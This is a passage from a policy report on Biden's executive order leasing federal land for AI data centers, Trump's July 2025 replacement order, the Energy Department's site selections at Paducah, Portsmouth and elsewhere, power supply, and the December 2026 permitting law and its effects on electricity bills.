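A later president could not easily have escaped a signed lease by revoking the order, because a lease is a contract. But the departments did not have to choose winners until more than five months into Trump's term. Even the first deadline, for naming sites, came 39 days after the inauguration. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Biden Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Data Centers and Energy Infrastructure* (2025) warned that the new administration could soon rescind the order.

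Biden pushed for the order partly because technology companies were looking at subsidies for data centers in the Middle East, according to Scientific American's *Biden Opens Publicly Owned Land to Data Centers Run on Clean Energy*. Signing it also gave Trump a detailed program to keep or amend, but companies had little reason to prepare expensive bids until they knew which he would do.

### Reactions in January 2025

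Technology groups generally welcomed the order, whereas chip companies had been hostile to the export rule the day before. The trade group INCOMPAS (2025) commended the order and said that without new energy supplies and data centers "we can't win".

Environmental groups were divided. Karen Orenstein called the order "unwise" in Friends of the Earth's *Biden Administration's Move to Expand Data Centers for AI*, predicting that data centers would prolong the use of fossil fuels and raise electricity prices. In Environment America's *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025), Johanna Neumann doubted that all AI was worthwhile but supported the order's environmental safeguards. Abe Scarr of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund liked the rule that developers pay for grid upgrades. Neumann and Scarr urged Trump to keep the protections.

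The critics who had written to Sullivan and others in December got part of what they wanted. Public Citizen and its allies had asked that technology companies pay all the costs of new power, preferably under contract, and the lease terms required this. They had also demanded that all new electricity be renewable and that data centers relying on gas get no regulatory help, but Biden accepted nuclear power and allowed gas with carbon capture. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of five senators who had also written that month, praised the order for recognizing the risks to the grid and the climate but doubted that Trump would carry it out.

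*This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, a High Country News article in Mother Jones, argued that Biden had set a dangerous precedent by offering public land to some of the world's richest companies, especially when Trump would choose the builders. It also warned that projects could escape the usual environmental review. Some parts of a project could, but the order still required any site reviews required by law. The White House answered that the quickest procedure would apply only to work without significant environmental effects. Just Security still worried that the 2025 deadline put winning the AI race ahead of careful study.

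Republicans supported the order's aim more than its conditions. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that faster permits and new data centers matched some Republicans' goals, although Trump had promised to scrap Biden's AI policies. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who chaired the House panel that funds the Energy Department, told Axios that incoming officials were "all in" on nuclear and gas. Representative Bob Latta stressed that data centers needed baseload power, which comes from plants that run around the clock. Hourly matching addressed the same need but ruled out ordinary gas plants, which many Republicans favored.

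Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought federal land might appeal to the new administration if permits were too difficult to get elsewhere. He said in S&P Global's *Biden executive order seeks to boost AI data centers, clean power* (2025) that he expected the administration to set different conditions on energy. When Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the White House objected to its "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order did set climate requirements, but none of its lease terms dealt with diversity.

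## What became of the policy after Sullivan left office?

Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, then revoked it on July 23, 2025. He kept the plan to open federal land to data centers but dropped nearly all the conditions for using the land. By December 2026 the Energy Department had chosen developers for three former nuclear weapons and uranium sites, but none of the sites had a working AI data center. Congress had also passed a permitting law that went further than any president could alone.

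### The search for sites in early 2025

Biden had told the Energy Department to name at least three sites by February 28, 2025, if possible. In April it published a list of 16, including a closed uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, described in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Alongside the list, the department asked companies for advice on building AI infrastructure on its land. The law firm Pillsbury treats that request as the groundwork for Trump's action in July.

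The department's request for advice did not invite bids, which it was supposed to do by March 31. It asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in late October and for Paducah in November, when the order was no longer in force. The department offered more sites than Biden had asked for, but it missed the deadlines for inviting bids and choosing winners.

Others continued to make Sullivan's argument after he left office. In *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Department of Energy that slow permits and scarce power would increasingly push companies to build abroad. It called making land available "a national security imperative". It also asked for realistic project schedules and stronger protection against theft and sabotage than ordinary commercial standards provide.

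### What Trump kept and what he dropped

Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers many more projects than Biden's, which was mainly about frontier data centers on federal land. Any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI can qualify, whether it is on public or private land. So can factories that make chips or turbines, and the power plants and lines that serve data centers.

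| Subject | Biden's order | Trump's order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Leases on Defense and Energy land, with deadlines | Leases or other permission on Defense, Energy and Interior land, with no deadlines | Kept, without a timetable |
| Permits | Shared environmental studies and exemptions, mostly for federal sites | More exemptions and revised pollution rules, on private land too | Kept and expanded |
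| Clean power | New clean supply to match use in every hour | No requirement | Dropped |
| Labor | Departments consider bidders' labor plans | No requirement | Dropped |
| Who pays | Companies pay for power, lines and reviews | No rule on costs, and possible federal loans, grants and tax incentives | Replaced with subsidies |
| Security | Standards for buildings, computers and model weights, and checks on investors | General security conditions, mainly for military bases | Mostly dropped |
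| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement | Dropped |

The two presidents' approaches to permits differed mainly in degree. Both wanted more categorical exclusions and turned to the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to change regulations under the main air, water and toxic waste laws. Agencies would study the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, rather than project by project.

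He also narrowed when federal money triggers an environmental review. If the government finances less than half of a project, agencies presume that the money alone does not require a review. A company could borrow $9 billion from the government for a $20 billion data center without triggering one, though a lease on federal land or a wetlands permit still might.

Trump's order changed the rules on power sources. It supports equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and for other sources that can run on demand, but does not name wind or solar. A data center that buys solar power can still qualify, though its owner gets no advantage from buying it.

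Departments can still write security or labor terms into a lease, but they no longer have to. The land program continued without its only guaranteed form of inspection, the access to models that Biden had tried to obtain for the AI Safety Institute in exchange for land. This was the biggest loss for anyone who thought the best reason to build data centers in the US was that the government could inspect what happened in them.

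### The federal sites by December 2026

| Site | Companies | Planned size | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 GW | Still negotiating with the county in November 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen in July 2026, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 2 GW of power on site | Lease talks from July 2026 |
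| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two parcels, 245 acres in all | Department has turned down proposals for now |

Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, is by far the largest. The Energy Department is working there with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on what it expects to be the largest data center and power complex in the world, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Nvidia agreed to support the financing of the first five gigawatts and will be their only chip supplier.

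Shillcock (2026) reported in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* that construction should take six years. In Cincinnati in October, an assistant energy secretary was still promoting the project's $33 billion energy investment (Steffen (2026), *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). On November 18, Pike County (2026) published an outline of its proposed deal with SB Energy and invited public comments before finalizing it. The county expected construction to begin before the end of 2026, about six weeks away.

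At Paducah, Brookfield will run the data center and NextEra will build the power plant. The investment exceeds $100 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). State regulators still have to approve the power agreement. The government has to keep cleaning up the polluted site around the new buildings, which it expects to finish in 2065.

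The department's nuclear security agency picked the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River, which once made material for nuclear weapons (World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026)). The department received proposals for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline, but then decided to concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman gave Pounds no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

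Biden had wanted construction to start by January 1, 2026, and full operation by the end of 2027. Paducah should be finished around the end of 2031 and Portsmouth probably around 2032, though some of Portsmouth's buildings could open sooner. Revoking the order may have caused delays, but Biden had allowed only three months between inviting bids and announcing winners. At Paducah this took about eight months, even though the new administration wanted to move fast and had removed most of the conditions.

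OpenAI's 2024 job estimate also looks optimistic compared with plans for the new sites. OpenAI expected about 4,000 permanent staff at a five-gigawatt site. SB Energy expects about 2,500 at a campus twice that size, which is less than a third as many per gigawatt.

### How the new data centers will get their power

The federal program now includes ordinary gas plants, which Biden's order ruled out. NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries for the 1.8-gigawatt Paducah campus. The department promises that generation and storage will exceed the campus's needs and that the surplus will go to the regional grid.

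That surplus could be small. Batteries store electricity but don't produce any, so at full load the margin is 0.2 gigawatts:

2.0 gigawatts of gas − 1.8 gigawatts of demand = 0.2 gigawatts

A campus running at full load all year would use 15.8 terawatt-hours. The gas plant would need a capacity factor of 90% to supply that, before counting battery losses. If part of the plant shut down for repairs, the campus would soon need grid power. The surplus would be larger if the data center ran below its maximum, as many do.

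Outside the federal sites, the department's largest commitment is a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, completed in February 2026. The department expects the loans to add more than 16 gigawatts of generation that can run on demand and to save customers $7 billion. The generation planned at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River brings the total to about 30 gigawatts. That is at the low end of the "tens or even hundreds" of gigawatts Sullivan had asked for within a few years, but much of it will arrive late, and at least some of it isn't the clean power he wanted.

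Nuclear power is further off. Trump wants to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and the department aims to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. It hopes to get five gigawatts sooner by increasing the output of existing reactors. It has also lent $1.52 billion to reopen the Palisades plant in Michigan and $1 billion toward Constellation's restart at Three Mile Island. TerraPower, which is building a new type of reactor in Wyoming, received its construction permit only in March 2026.

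Most of these figures describe plans, loans and permits, so they show little about how much additional electricity data centers have received since 2024. Demand is still rising. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, estimates that data centers could use 11.8% of US electricity (range 9.5% to 15.3%) by the end of the decade, up from 4.4% in 2023. The laboratory bases its estimate on expected shipments of computing equipment and does not directly model whether the grid can supply enough power. If it can't, some of that equipment may sit idle or go abroad.

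Connecting to the grid remains a major obstacle, as it was when the task force met in 2024. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider faster ways of linking large users to transmission lines. Eight months later, the commission identified problems for regional grid operators to fix. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed. The organization that oversees grid reliability has warned that the delays also make demand harder to forecast, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Shifting opening dates make it hard for utilities to plan power plants for these customers.

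### The permitting law of December 2026

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The Senate had passed it in November and the House on December 1, by 249 votes to 176. House Democrats split, with 46 voting for it and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

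President Trump signed a law that limits lawsuits over infrastructure permits and shortens reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act. It gives the federal government more power to approve certain large transmission lines. It also protects permits already issued, a provision renewable energy companies wanted. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, called the law Washington's most consequential energy overhaul in years.

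Several of these provisions address problems that Biden's order could not, such as state and county approval for new power lines. Only Congress could give the federal government much more authority over that approval. Trump justified the law partly as a way to compete with China (One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026)), which was close to Sullivan's reasoning in 2024. But none of the main provisions deals with the security or testing of AI models.

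House Democratic leaders said the law "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", weakens tribal sovereignty and eliminates judicial review. The claim about judicial review seems too strong, since Geman describes new limits on lawsuits rather than an end to them. The leaders also objected, with more justification, that the law does not guarantee that Trump's officials will approve low-carbon projects. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had pressed Sullivan and others on data centers in December 2024, was one of the law's four sponsors and promised to watch closely how agencies apply it.

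### Electricity bills and local opposition

Biden's order required companies building data centers on federal land to cover their own costs, to keep the projects from raising household bills. That protection ended with the order, and power costs were rising when Trump signed the new law. Utilities also pass on the cost of fuel, storm damage and old equipment, so rising bills alone don't prove that data centers are to blame. The evidence is stronger that the rules for sharing costs were inadequate.

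In July 2026, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had not settled who pays for grid upgrades in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest (Howland (2026), *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October, the Energy Department pressed PJM to track whether planned data centers open, shrink or are canceled, so that the customers responsible for new power plants bear the cost (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Without this tracking, households may end up paying for a plant that a utility built for a data center that never opened.

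Trump's substitute for Biden's cost rules is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to build or buy new power for their data centers, pay for the necessary grid upgrades and negotiate separate electricity rates. The pledge has the advantage over Biden's order of applying beyond federal land, but a lease would have been easier to enforce. Latitude Media describes the special rates that utilities have begun setting for data centers as essentially binding versions of the White House's principles.

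The new law should make part of the promise compulsory. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examined the bill a month before it passed. The bill required utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to reduce other customers' charges. The paper estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under existing policy. A consulting firm produced the forecast with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, and the actual amount will depend on how regulators write the rules.

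Paying for power lines does not settle every local objection. Anderson and Roane counties, around Oak Ridge, adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though these don't apply within the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a regional environmental group, called for an 18-month national pause. Pounds found no official link between the opposition and the department's decision to look elsewhere.

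Pike County is bargaining instead. SB Energy would get a 15-year property tax exemption on each building in return for payments to local schools and governments. If it built all 17 planned buildings, it would pay $1.5 billion, with $120 million in early payments and the rest at $92 million a year. The early payments would be due even if no building were running, which would protect the county if the project stalled. The annual payments would be lower if SB Energy built fewer buildings.

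### What would have happened anyway?

Companies wanted these data centers before Biden's order offered them land. OpenAI had already requested five-gigawatt sites, and Constellation had already made its reactor deal with Microsoft. Trump's preference for gas and faster permits did not come from Sullivan. The Energy Department cited two of Trump's January 2025 orders as its reason for seeking proposals for Oak Ridge.

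The stronger case for a lasting effect concerns the land. When the Energy Department published its list of 16 sites, Biden's order was still in force and told the department to look for sites. One of the 16, Paducah, now has a developer. Trump's officials might have thought of using old nuclear sites themselves, since the land, water and transmission lines were already there, but the instruction they inherited probably saved them some months.

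Only the Biden administration had tied the use of federal land to hourly clean power and model testing, and both requirements ended with the order. The principle that data centers should pay their own costs later returned with support from both parties. Rising power bills are a more likely reason for its return than the order, under which no company ever signed a lease.
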